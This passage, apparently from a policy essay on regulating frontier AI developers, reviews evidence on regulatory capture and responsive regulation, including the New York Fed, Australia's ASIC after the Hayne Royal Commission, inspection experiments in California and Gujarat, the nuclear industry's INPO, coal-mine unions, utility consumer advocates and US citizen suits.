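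Veltrop and de Haan doubt that rotation would help because, they say, time at the agency had no effect on how far supervisors identified with the sector. But in their regression, supervisors who had served longer identified slightly more with the sector, and the difference was statistically significant, as one would expect if contact leads to capture. The survey recorded years as a supervisor, not years spent with the same bank, so it cannot show what rotation between banks would achieve. Veltrop and de Haan recommend strengthening supervisors' pride in their profession instead. Among supervisors who already felt this pride strongly, identifying with the sector did no measurable harm to performance, which is some support for the professional norms that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

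According to an overview from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes, though researchers have begun to collect better data. The evidence here suggests that a career in industry changes how some regulators think. Its effect on their actions seems to vary by agency, and a general ban on hiring from industry would need stronger evidence.

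### Examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and places examiners inside them. In 2009 it commissioned David Beim, a finance professor, to study what its supervisors could learn from the financial crisis, and gave him free access. According to Bloomberg News, his report found that examiners needed the bankers' goodwill to do their work and often thought "a non-confrontational style" would help.

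The examiners themselves made this argument for cooperation, but Beim found that cooperation had gone wrong. A number of people told him that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, had looked for problems less aggressively as a result, and had not followed up forcefully on those they found. According to Common Dreams (2014), one supervisor called this "regulatory capture". Gatekeepers gained power from secrecy and used that power to protect the banks they supervised.

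Beim also found faults that greater distance from banks would not have cured. Managers decided by consensus, layers of vetting watered down examiners' findings, and examiners kept quiet for fear of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. His evidence came largely from what people said after a disaster, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked at arm's length.

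Defenders of responsive regulation can argue that the New York Fed never practised it. Its supervisors cooperated with banks but seldom got tougher when a bank failed to respond, and no outside group could see what they knew. It is less clear that the New York Fed could easily have corrected itself. In 2014, five years after Beim's report, a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing said that former employees had come forward with troubling accounts of the teams examining JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, including struggles between examiners and a lack of respect for expertise.

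### ASIC and the Hayne Royal Commission

Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), is a closer test because it had the intermediate sanctions that the pyramid requires. In December 2017 the government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to investigate misconduct in banking, pensions and financial services.

Hayne's interim report, quoted in The New Daily (2018), said that in dealing with large institutions ASIC had brought criminal prosecutions only against individuals and had seldom sought civil penalties. It preferred enforceable undertakings, which are negotiated promises that a court can enforce. A company giving one typically admitted only that ASIC had reasonable grounds for concern. ASIC also issued infringement notices, which work like parking fines. A company that paid one admitted nothing, and the law then barred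 ASIC from taking it to court over the same breach.

On paper these measures are steps in an enforcement pyramid, where each step is supposed to lead to a harsher one if the firm does not reform. The infringement notice undermined this because the company could pay a modest sum to remove the next step, at least for that offence. A commentator in ifa, a trade publication for Australian financial advisers, noted Hayne's observation that ASIC had agreed with the major banks on these notices as the outcome of a case.

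ASIC was much more willing to prosecute small firms. The same commentator reports that 70 percent of its enforcement outcomes came from a team that dealt with small businesses. Most of that team's work concerned offences for which ASIC did not have to prove intent, such as a director's failure to help the liquidator of a failed company. This pattern illustrates Pearce and Tombs's argument well. However, the figure reflects the number of cases rather than their importance, and simple cases will dominate any such count.

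Hayne (2019), in *Final Report*, put applying and enforcing the law first among his general rules for reform. He wanted ASIC to stop asking first how to resolve a matter by negotiation and to start by asking "why not litigate?" According to the University of Queensland's summary, he understood that officials settled to avoid the cost, delay and uncertainty of a trial, but he did not believe that making firms compensate their customers would deter profitable misconduct. Repayment alone can leave misconduct profitable. If a bank overcharges its customers by $10 million and regulators catch half of such cases, a bank that only has to repay the money still gains $5 million on average.

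Hayne also thought that negotiation had become a deeply entrenched habit at ASIC, and that serious offences called for "public denunciation of, and punishment for, wrongdoing" (quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights). In its response, ASIC (2019) did not dispute this. It acknowledged the report's focus on its enforcement culture and said it had already adopted the "why not litigate?" approach. According to the law firm Allens, Daniel Crennan, a senior ASIC official, proposed a separate enforcement office that would favour deterrence and punishment through the courts over negotiated outcomes. Such an office would create some of the distance that critics want, because the staff who decide whether to sue a bank would not be those who deal with it every week.

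### Whether the theory shares the blame

Defenders of Ayres and Braithwaite can fairly say that ASIC failed to apply their theory. It rarely escalated to the tougher sanctions in their pyramid with big banks, so the banks had little reason to take its gentler measures seriously. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, Braithwaite says that the number of prosecutions seems to be a weak predictor of compliance, but that prosecutions are critical when they lead people to take the lower levels of the pyramid more seriously and think harder about how to comply. By that standard, ASIC needed to prosecute some large institutions, but not necessarily to prefer going to court in general.

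Many Australian agencies were already avoiding prosecution in the mid-1980s, before responsive regulation was known, so the theory did not create the habit of leniency either.

Still, a theory of regulation is advice to officials, so it is reasonable to judge it partly by what ordinary officials will do with it. Persuasion is cheap and pleasant, while each step up the pyramid costs money and risks a defeat in court or a call from a politician. Ayres and Braithwaite know that regulators dislike conflict, yet they tell them to start with persuasion, the step where regulators would most like to stay. They also expect a successful regulator to use severe sanctions rarely, so a low number of prosecutions could mean either that firms are obeying the law or that officials are avoiding a fight. And because an agency can adopt the gentle part of the pyramid whenever it likes, but a public-interest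 group needs legislation before it has standing to sue, the theory is likely to be put into practice without its main safeguard.

That leaves the theory with some responsibility, though its critics have a similar problem. A rule requiring officials to punish every offence does not give them the money to do it. They may prosecute the easiest targets, as ASIC did with the directors of small failed companies, and leave the banks alone. Hayne's question is useful because officials then have to justify not going to court, whereas under a purely cooperative approach they have to justify going. A regulator could apply it to serious or repeated offences and still use persuasion for the rest.

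### What distance costs

Firms volunteer more information to an agency they trust, so a distant regulator learns less. Reiss reports that airlines used the US aviation regulator's voluntary reporting schemes more after 2001, when the regulator formally promised not to use the reports to punish anyone or release them to the public. By 2009 it had made agreements with seventy-three airlines. Reiss also cites Michael Cohen, an expert on medication errors, who argues that people give less detail when the law forces them to report, because they are mainly protecting themselves.

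These examples concern accidents that the airline or the hospital also wanted to prevent. A bank that profits from overcharging its customers has much less reason to volunteer that information, however friendly its regulator is. A regulator that keeps its distance therefore loses less information when firms profit from the offence.

Keeping regulators at a distance can also reduce their expertise. Dutch supervisors hire from the financial industry because its products keep changing and they need staff who understand them. An agency that refuses to hire such people, or moves its inspectors on before they have learned how a firm works, may rely more on the firm's own explanations.

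The other drawback is legalism, in which officials enforce pointless rules and managers bring in lawyers. The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan called the result "regulatory unreasonableness". Going to court is also slow and risky, and a regulator that loses to a large company may be less willing to try again.

How much this matters depends on what a regulator can find out for itself. An inspector can sample a river without the factory's cooperation, but nobody can judge a bank's risk model or a new drug that way. A regulator that keeps its distance may then have to accept or reject what the firm says without knowing whether it is true.

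## Whether cooperative enforcement improves compliance: the evidence

Researchers have tested some of the claims that supporters of close relations and supporters of distance make about what gets firms to obey the law. There is fairly good evidence that inspections make firms safer and cleaner. The evidence that a mixture of measures works better than a single one is weaker. There is very little evidence on whether a regulator should answer each firm in kind, which is what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

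### What inspections achieve

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries. Agencies often inspect workplaces that have just had a bad year, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so an inspection can look effective when it did nothing. An inspection can also look harmful, because inspectors who find a firm's injury log incomplete make the firm record more of its injuries.

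Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, which happened to provide a way round the first problem. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 firms inspected this way with 409 similar firms that were not. To deal with the second problem, they counted workers' compensation claims instead of relying on the firms' logs. Levine (2012) described the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. After an inspection, firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than they would otherwise have had, and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years.

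The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or put firms out of business. Their estimate of the effect on sales was imprecise, though, and was consistent with anything from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise.

Levine called this kind of design the "gold standard", but the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that had been drawn. Injury trends were similar in both groups before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

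The study compares inspected firms with uninspected ones, so it cannot show what the inspectors did that helped. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector, or started paying more attention to safety. Either a strict inspector or a friendly one could have these effects.

Research on pollution supports the same conclusion. According to Carrigan and Harrington, one study of American pulp and paper mills found that each inspection cut average discharges by about 20 percent, and another found that inspections in Quebec cut them by about 28 percent.

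### Letting inspectors choose

Critics of discretion would rather have inspectors follow a fixed schedule than choose which firms to visit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested something close to this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). According to J-PAL, the research centre that ran the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 481 industrial plants to receive extra inspections and left 479 others under the usual system. Each plant in the first group was due one visit in the first quarter and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

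The plants in the first group received more than twice as many inspections as the others, yet they complied only slightly more. The random visits uncovered fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these results and estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

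The threefold difference comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model. Inspectors had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and would have done even better with good monitoring. But the trial is strong evidence that taking away inspectors' discretion can waste much of their effort. It shows that they were good at guessing which plants to visit, but does not show whether they were too soft on the owners once they got there.

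Random inspections helped more in California than in Gujarat, perhaps because the California study compared inspected firms with firms that had received no inspection in at least two years, while the Gujarat trial added visits to a system that already reached many of the worst plants. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities, but it used its discretion about when to impose these costly penalties. A plant slightly over the limit may have had little reason to fear an extra visit.

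### Fines, advice and leniency

Scholz helped build the theoretical case for cooperation, but his research with Wayne Gray, which Carrigan and Harrington review, found that workplace inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by 22 percent. A fine can also affect other firms. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine against a pulp or paper mill cut the chance of a violation across the state by 64 percent in the following year. This gives some support to Ayres and Braithwaite's idea that a well-known victory can strengthen a regulator's credibility.

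However, news of a penalty does not always reach the firms it should deter. In a survey of 233 American companies, employees could often remember a fine or a prison sentence at another company, but generally underestimated how common and how large penalties were. When they heard about actual cases, they were more likely to say they would review their compliance programmes than change their practices.

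Advice seems to help some firms more than others. Sarah Stafford studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's programme for explaining hazardous-waste rules to regulated businesses. The agency's regional programmes made violations less likely at sites that produced small amounts of waste, but not at those that produced large amounts, possibly because large producers already know the rules. Stafford concluded that the regional programmes could not replace deterrence.

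Compliance can be poor when a regulator cooperates without getting tougher, as it was in Canada's pulp and paper industry. Canadian officials negotiated the standards with industry and gave mills that broke them a schedule for complying. Kathryn Harrison examined the mills' 1987 discharges and called the implementation of the standards a "profound failure". Officials had spent much of their effort renegotiating deadlines and lowering standards. Canadian mills were 17 to 29 percent less compliant than American ones, though differences in the size of the mills and the quality of their self-reported data may explain part of the gap. Ayres and Braithwaite could fairly say that this was not the system they proposed, because it rarely punished anyone.

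Cooperative schemes can also look better than they are. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, runs Voluntary Protection Programs that recognise firms with good safety systems, and it reports that members have far fewer injuries than average for their industries. Levine points out that a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. If 100 ordinary firms adopted the programmes' methods and the methods did nothing, some would still, by luck, have fewer injuries two years later. Only those firms could join, so the members would appear to have improved a great deal.

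### Cooperation and its opponents

*Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz, 1991) provides the most direct evidence for cooperation. It compared workplace safety enforcement across American states and found that enforcement reduced injuries more when it was cooperative. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory better than a finding that cooperation works alone would, because they want cooperation to make the rest of enforcement more effective. But nobody assigned states to be cooperative, so the states that were may also have had different industries, better-trained inspectors or unions that were easier to work with. Statistical adjustments can remove only the differences that a researcher has measured.

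Scholz also found that the people the law was meant to benefit opposed and sabotaged cooperation. He explains this with two games, one inside the other. In the inner game, an inspector and a firm can both gain by cooperating. In the outer game, political groups fight over how the agency behaves, and the law's supporters have trouble controlling officials who use their own judgement. A union can count fines, but it cannot easily tell whether an inspector waived one because the firm deserved it or because the inspector had grown too friendly with the manager. The union may therefore prefer strict enforcement even if more of its members get hurt.

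This is a problem for tripartism, which would give such groups more power. Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that the groups distrusted cooperation because they lacked information that tripartism would provide. Scholz's explanation is consistent with that reply, but his results do not show that better-informed groups would have behaved differently.

Leniency is easy to mistake for cooperation in studies of this kind. Some American states run their own workplace inspections, while federal inspectors cover the rest. Morantz, in *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization*, found that state inspectors seemed to enforce construction rules less strictly than federal ones, and that repeat inspections of the same site or firm significantly reduced later violations only under federal inspectors. One would expect this result if state inspectors were merely lenient, so it is little evidence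 about a regulator that cooperates with good firms and punishes bad ones.

### Mixtures of measures

Systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets set criteria and combine their results, draw on much more evidence. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies of how law and its enforcement affect corporate offending. The studies differed so much that most of the averages combine fewer than ten results. The table gives the averages for company-level offending in studies that measured correlations at a single point in time. A positive number means more enforcement went with less offending.

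| Type of enforcement | Results combined | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several types together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the mixture of several types has an interval wholly above zero. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.114 accounts for about 1.3 percent of the variation in offending (0.114² = 0.013). The interval for punitive sanctions overlaps most of the interval for mixtures, so these figures do not show that a mixture works better than punishment alone.

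There are other reasons for caution. Published studies of mixtures reported significantly stronger effects than unpublished ones, so disappointing results may have been less likely to be published. Among studies of individual offenders, mixtures appeared less effective in experiments than in studies with weaker designs. Studies that compare companies at a single point in time cannot show whether enforcement reduced offending or agencies were already treating law-abiding companies differently.

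The result for inspections and other regulatory policy depends heavily on how researchers measured it. Taken together, the eighteen correlations in the table link these policies to slightly more offending, while eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large reduction of 0.87 standard deviations. If inspectors go where they expect trouble, inspections would be correlated with offending even if every visit reduced it. That is a good reason to give the California and Gujarat studies more weight than the average.

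*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 80 results from 58 studies. It again found a consistent effect for mixtures, on both individuals and companies, and compared this approach to responsive regulation. It also suggested that regular inspections combined with cooperation or education might have a substantial impact. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in *What Works?*. In 2020 three of the researchers published *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a plan for an updated review, and 3ie lists the update as ongoing.

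Braithwaite lists the 2016 review among publications that he says provide evidence that responsive regulation is effective. His published response, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), praised the researchers' diligence while accepting that most of the tests had limits. The review supports his view that regulators should not depend on one kind of measure. But an agency that inspects every firm on a fixed schedule and fines every violation also uses a mixture of measures, and it ignores whether a firm has been cooperative. The results for mixtures therefore cannot show that responding to each firm's behaviour adds anything.

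### Tit-for-tat itself

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tried to test responsiveness directly. They point out that Ayres and Braithwaite's ideas grew out of a good deal of fieldwork, but that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. Nielsen and Parker asked Australian businesses how the competition regulator had reacted to them during an investigation, and how it had responded to what they did next.

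They looked for both a tit-for-tat version of responsive regulation and one based on restorative justice, an approach to wrongdoing that focuses on repairing harm and relationships.

Businesses reported little tit-for-tat enforcement. Where it occurred, there was slight evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but it did not improve their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative version improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped that a regulator could improve both at once, but these results suggest that each approach may improve only one.

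One weakness of this kind of survey is that a company with something to hide may be more likely to call its regulator unreasonable. But firms' perceptions still matter, because tit-for-tat gives a firm a reason to cooperate only if the firm notices when the regulator escalates.

Studies have found little tit-for-tat enforcement in practice. Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, found a similar gap between the enforcement pyramid and how ASIC, the Australian corporate regulator, used its civil penalties. Dietrich Earnhart and Robert Glicksman asked people at American chemical facilities about enforcement of the Clean Water Act. Carrigan and Harrington report that 96.2 percent called it generally cooperative and 2.7 percent generally coercive, although answers to more detailed questions showed some of each.

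Escalation is hard to evaluate for the same reason inspections are. A responsive regulator reserves its toughest measures for the worst firms, so those firms will tend to have the worst records even if the measures work. A convincing trial might randomly assign some firms to tit-for-tat, some to constant persuasion and some to constant strictness, then measure pollution or injuries without relying on inspectors' records. None of the studies here did this. Officials might reasonably refuse to let a dangerous firm go unpunished for the sake of an experiment.

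### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry resembles frontier AI more closely than nursing homes or paper mills do. It has few companies, its technology is hard for outsiders to judge, and an accident at one company can damage all the others. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the industry responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants.

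No law required this. Devanney, a writer on nuclear power who is scathing about the public regulator, attributes the industry's quick response to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor operators share the cost of a severe accident at any plant. Each operator therefore had a financial interest in how well the others ran their plants. The plants pay for INPO, and its inspectors are experienced operators who know where to look for problems. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO keeps its reviews confidential, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, still licenses the plants and can order one to close.

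Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the fullest account of INPO's early years. He describes poor safety before the accident and a transformation afterwards, and he gives INPO much of the credit. He thinks the case shows that an industry can regulate itself remarkably well, and that other important industries could learn from it. He calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation". This arrangement looks much like the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for whole industries.

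It is difficult to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because it inspected every American plant, leaving none for comparison. The accident also led to more government regulation and tougher enforcement, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) traces the improvement further back, to the gradual break-up of the favourable political and regulatory environment that the industry had enjoyed since 1954. If that is right, some of the improvement came from greater distance between government and industry.

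INPO also could not always get a badly run plant to improve. It had been inspecting American plants for years when, in 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. In 1996 the campaign group POGO complained that the commission itself had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. A regulator that leaves so many improvements unverified is a weaker backstop for a private inspectorate than its legal powers suggest.

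An INPO for AI would also lack some of the conditions that helped the original. Most nuclear plants in the 1980s belonged to utilities that sold electricity in separate areas, so one company could help another run its reactor safely without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector from a rival company might learn something commercially valuable. Unlike reactor operators, developers also do not share the cost of one another's accidents. They may still fear that a disaster at one company would bring harsh laws for all of them, but that threat is less definite than a payment owed under an insurance scheme.

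### Why the results vary

In some industries, cheating is very hard to detect. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives the example of English sea fisheries. Boats move around and land their catches in many places, and inspectors can check only a small proportion of them. Enforcing the quotas therefore relies heavily on crews' reports of their own catches, and many crews under-report. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, concluded that nobody could determine how many violations went undetected.

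Scholz's pollution example shows how much detection matters. In it, a firm that cheats for one year saves $1 million and, if the regulator notices, loses $2 million the next year. At Scholz's estimated discount factor of 0.8, that loss is worth $1.6 million today. The expected loss is $1.6 million times the chance of detection, so cheating pays whenever that chance is below 1/1.6, or 62.5 percent. In a fishery, the chance is probably far lower, so tit-for-tat would fail there even if every official followed it perfectly.

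Baldwin and Black also argue that many firms respond more to competition or industry culture than to the regulator. Starting with persuasion wastes time on a firm that will never listen to advice. It may be dangerous where a single violation could cause a catastrophe, because the regulator may not get a chance to escalate. Moving back down the pyramid can also be difficult, since a firm may no longer trust officials who have just taken it to court.

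Baldwin and Black want regulators to consider not only a firm's compliance record but also how the firm thinks and operates, the institutions around the regulator, how different measures affect one another, whether the regulator's own methods are working, and changes in any of these. They developed the idea partly through fifty interviews with officials at the British environment department. The advice is sensible, but agencies with the fewest resources would find it hardest to follow. Baldwin and Black acknowledge the concern that such detailed analysis may be impractical when time and money are limited.

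Even a well-resourced regulator may lack political support. Parker calls one result of this the compliance trap, an idea from research on the Australian competition regulator. Fines are often too small to deter a large company, so a responsive regulator also tries to convince managers that what they did was wrong. This is difficult if politicians and business leaders regard the offence, such as fixing prices with a competitor, as fairly normal. Managers then resent a stern regulator as a bully. If the regulator softens its message to avoid this conflict, managers have no reason to think they did anything seriously wrong.

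Allan Fels, who chaired the competition regulator, took the opposite course and used the media aggressively to promote tough enforcement. This sharply divided opinion. Parker and Nielsen argue in *The Fels Effect* that his supporters and critics each relied on a one-sided theory, with supporters believing in conflict and deterrence and critics in cooperation and voluntary compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped to end this dispute between deterrence and cooperation.

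Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues instead that the theory's record is mixed because most people adopted only part of it. Officials liked the pyramid because it gave them a theoretical justification for the professional independence they already wanted. Scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about how far the state should control business. Although gradual escalation proved hard to carry out, the pyramid drew most of the attention, and researchers neglected the larger questions about regulating capitalist economies that had been central to Ayres and Braithwaite.

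Most of the studies of inspections, penalties and escalation do not test tripartism. They examine only a regulator and a firm, so they cannot show how either would behave if a public-interest group were also involved.

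## Whether outside groups improve enforcement: the evidence

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism without testing it, and later researchers have mostly studied its parts separately. In several industries, workers, customers and campaigners have a seat in negotiations, access to the regulator's information or the right to enforce the rules. A few of these groups have something close to all three.

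### Safety committees in California

In the early 1980s, California's workplace safety agency left much of the daily oversight of some large construction sites to committees of managers and union representatives. Rees describes this scheme, the Cooperative Compliance Program, in *Reforming the Workplace* (1988), and Ayres and Braithwaite rely heavily on his account. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the regulations could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of the injuries that made workers miss work, but the committees could also deal with hazards that no rule covered. At a weekly meeting, someone would raise a problem, someone else would suggest a solution, and usually everyone agreed.

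When managers and workers disagreed, the managers refused to do anything that the workers could not show the regulations required. Either side could ask a state inspector to settle the point, but they rarely did. Some managers announced what the rules meant, and the workers deferred to them. One labour representative said of a superintendent that "he doesn't feel the need to explain his decisions". The small number of appeals is hard to interpret, because workers may have agreed with the managers or been reluctant to challenge them.

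The programme was also part of a move towards self-regulation for firms with good safety records. Managers at such firms may have been willing to fix hazards anyway, so the committees' success on easy problems is weak evidence of how they would do with a reluctant employer.

### Unions in coal mines

American coal miners' unions have more power than the California committees had. By the 1980s the United Mine Workers of America had safety committees at individual mines, supported by regional staff and a national office. Committee members accompany federal inspectors, attend the meetings before and after an inspection, and carry out their own inspections. A contract between the union and an association of coal companies also lets committee members shut down a dangerous section of a mine in extreme cases.

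In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared union and non-union mines using records from 2,645 underground mines between 1993 and 2010. After adjusting for differences such as size, age and mining method, she found that union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 in the whole period.

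Union mines reported over 25 percent more injuries of other kinds, including those that build up through repeated movements. Morantz thinks much of this difference comes from reporting. Miners who fear the boss may not report a sore back, while deaths are hard to hide. If non-union miners report less, union mines will look worst on the injuries that are easiest to hide and best on the hardest, which is the pattern she found. This may help explain why most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found union mines no safer than others, or even more dangerous. It also suggests that regulators learn more about what happens in union mines than in non-union ones.

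The study cannot establish that the safety committees prevented deaths. Union and non-union miners may differ in pay, age and experience, and Morantz had no data on these. She also could not learn much from mines that gained or lost a union. Only about 6 percent did, and at least half of those were going through an upheaval such as a change of owner or a collapse in production.

Most researchers believe that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case the study understates the benefit of a union. But companies that neglect safety might also be good at keeping unions out, which would lead the study to overstate the benefit. The benefit was greatest at large mines. That fits the idea that committees matter, since large mines can support stronger committees, but their unions may be stronger in other ways too.

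### Villagers and auditors in Indonesia

People who attend meetings may achieve little if they lack power or expertise. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports a randomised experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, government auditors were certain to check the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. In others, organisers sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials explained their spending, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what each should have cost.

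Making audits certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. The extra participation made little difference on average. The invitations reduced the theft of wages but not of materials. Workers know what they have been paid, and each has a personal reason to complain if it is too little. It is much harder to tell how much gravel lies under a road, and no one villager loses much when some goes missing.

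Olken's experiment shows that inviting more people to a meeting is a poor substitute for sending an auditor who can measure the road. It does not test tripartism, because the villagers had no right to take anyone to court. The auditors also announced their findings at public meetings, so public pressure may have contributed to the audits' success.

### Consumer advocates in utility regulation

Most American states pay professionals to represent the public when they regulate electricity companies. An electricity company usually has a local monopoly, so a state commission decides what it may charge. When the company wants to raise its prices, the commission holds a hearing much like a trial. For most of the twentieth century, nobody at these hearings had the job of representing customers. Companies had lawyers and experts, but a household would have saved too little to justify hiring its own.

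After energy prices rose sharply in the 1970s, many states created consumer advocates, offices that argue for customers before the state's utility commission. *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate* (Katz and Schneider, 2020) draws on its authors' own experience as advocates and interviews with ten others. Katz and Schneider consider three features essential: a legal duty to represent consumers, independence from the commission, and the right to challenge its decisions in court.

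Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, examined 1,349 reviews of electricity prices between 1980 and 2007. Where there was a consumer advocate, commissions allowed a return on equity 0.45 percentage points lower. Return on equity is shareholders' yearly profit as a percentage of the money they have invested. For the average company, which had $1.75 billion of equity, the reduction in allowed profit was about $7.9 million a year. A typical advocate's office had ten to fifteen staff and cost $1 million to $2 million a year. The average household saved only about $6 a year, too little for households to have organised an advocate for themselves.

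A 2006 Illinois case shows how an advocate can influence a decision. Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 percent. The Citizens Utility Board, a non-profit advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission settled on 10.045 percent, slightly below the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended. Commissioners cannot simply ignore such evidence, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in what the parties presented.

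Advocates may have saved households more at the expense of other customers than at the expense of shareholders. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that the way commissions divided costs between households and businesses saved the average household another $42 a year. They urge caution because only three states created an advocate during the years the estimate covers. If the estimate is right, advocates served households well, but not all of the saving was a gain for the public.

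States that create an advocate may also have commissions that are already inclined to favour consumers. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that state politics explained which states created an advocate better than rising fuel costs did. Fremeth and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the existence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints against government, to predict whether a state had an advocate. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.83 percentage points. But the method works only if the political attitudes that lead a state to have an ombudsman do not also influence its utility commissioners, and it is hard to be sure of that.

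Even if advocates caused the whole reduction, the study measures only their influence. It doesn't show that they were right to seek the reduction, since a company that earns too little may put off investment that its customers need.

### How advocates see confidential data

Advocates have a right to everything a company files in a price review, including its commercial secrets. Commissions make this possible with protective orders, which let the parties to a case read confidential material but forbid them to publish it. The company marks the documents it considers confidential. Under the Nebraska Public Service Commission's *Protective Order* (2026), these can include contracts, formulas and the models behind the company's prices, and the order also covers any information taken from them.

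The rules limit who can read the documents. According to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *How to File*, only the parties and their employees, witnesses and consultants may sign a protective order. The commission's *Protective Orders* provides a way to challenge a company's claim that something is confidential. Under the Maine Legislature's *Title 35-A, §1311-A*, Maine's commission can refuse access to a lawyer who asks in bad faith or will not respect a protective order. It can also withhold some information about a company's special contracts from lawyers whose clients are not parties to those contracts.

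The commission may sometimes close the hearing as well. Nevada's *NRS 703.196* lets the state's consumer protection bureau attend closed hearings and see the confidential records, but nobody who attends may reveal the information without the commission's permission. The commission must then consider in an open meeting whether any of it can be disclosed.

Protective orders can let an outside advocate see commercially secret evidence. This is less access than Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, because the public whom the advocate represents still cannot see it. If an advocate accepts a bad settlement based on a confidential price model, customers cannot check the model to see whether the advocate was careless or had become too friendly with the company. Would-be rivals cannot see the model either, which makes contestable guardianship difficult.

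A right to read documents also does not ensure that the company hands over the useful ones. Katz and Schneider complain that utilities "parsimoniously dole out the information that advocates need", so an advocate has to know enough about the business to ask for what is missing.

### Citizen suits

Since 1970, Congress has allowed private citizens to sue polluters under most of the main American environmental laws. Under the Clean Water Act, they must first give the polluter and the government sixty days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violations in court. A judge can order the polluter to comply and to pay a penalty to the US Treasury. The people who sue get none of the penalty, but the judge can make the polluter pay their legal costs.

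Environmental groups have brought many of these suits. The Clean Water Act makes their work easier by requiring factories to measure their own discharges and file public reports. A group can often prove a violation from the company's own figures, without an inspector or a source inside the plant. Groups therefore also have a reason to concentrate on violations that appear in the reports, even if other violations do more damage.

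The Supreme Court case *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows how such a suit can counter a lenient regulator. Laidlaw ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina that exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When the environmental group Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue, the company asked the state regulator to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution, let the group's suit proceed, and imposed a penalty of $405,800.

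The same judge found that Laidlaw had gained about $1.1 million by failing to comply, so even the larger penalty was less than its gain before legal costs. He also found no proof that the excess mercury had harmed the environment. Both supporters and critics of citizen suits can cite the case, since the group exposed a friendly settlement but the litigation took years and concerned a violation with no demonstrated damage.

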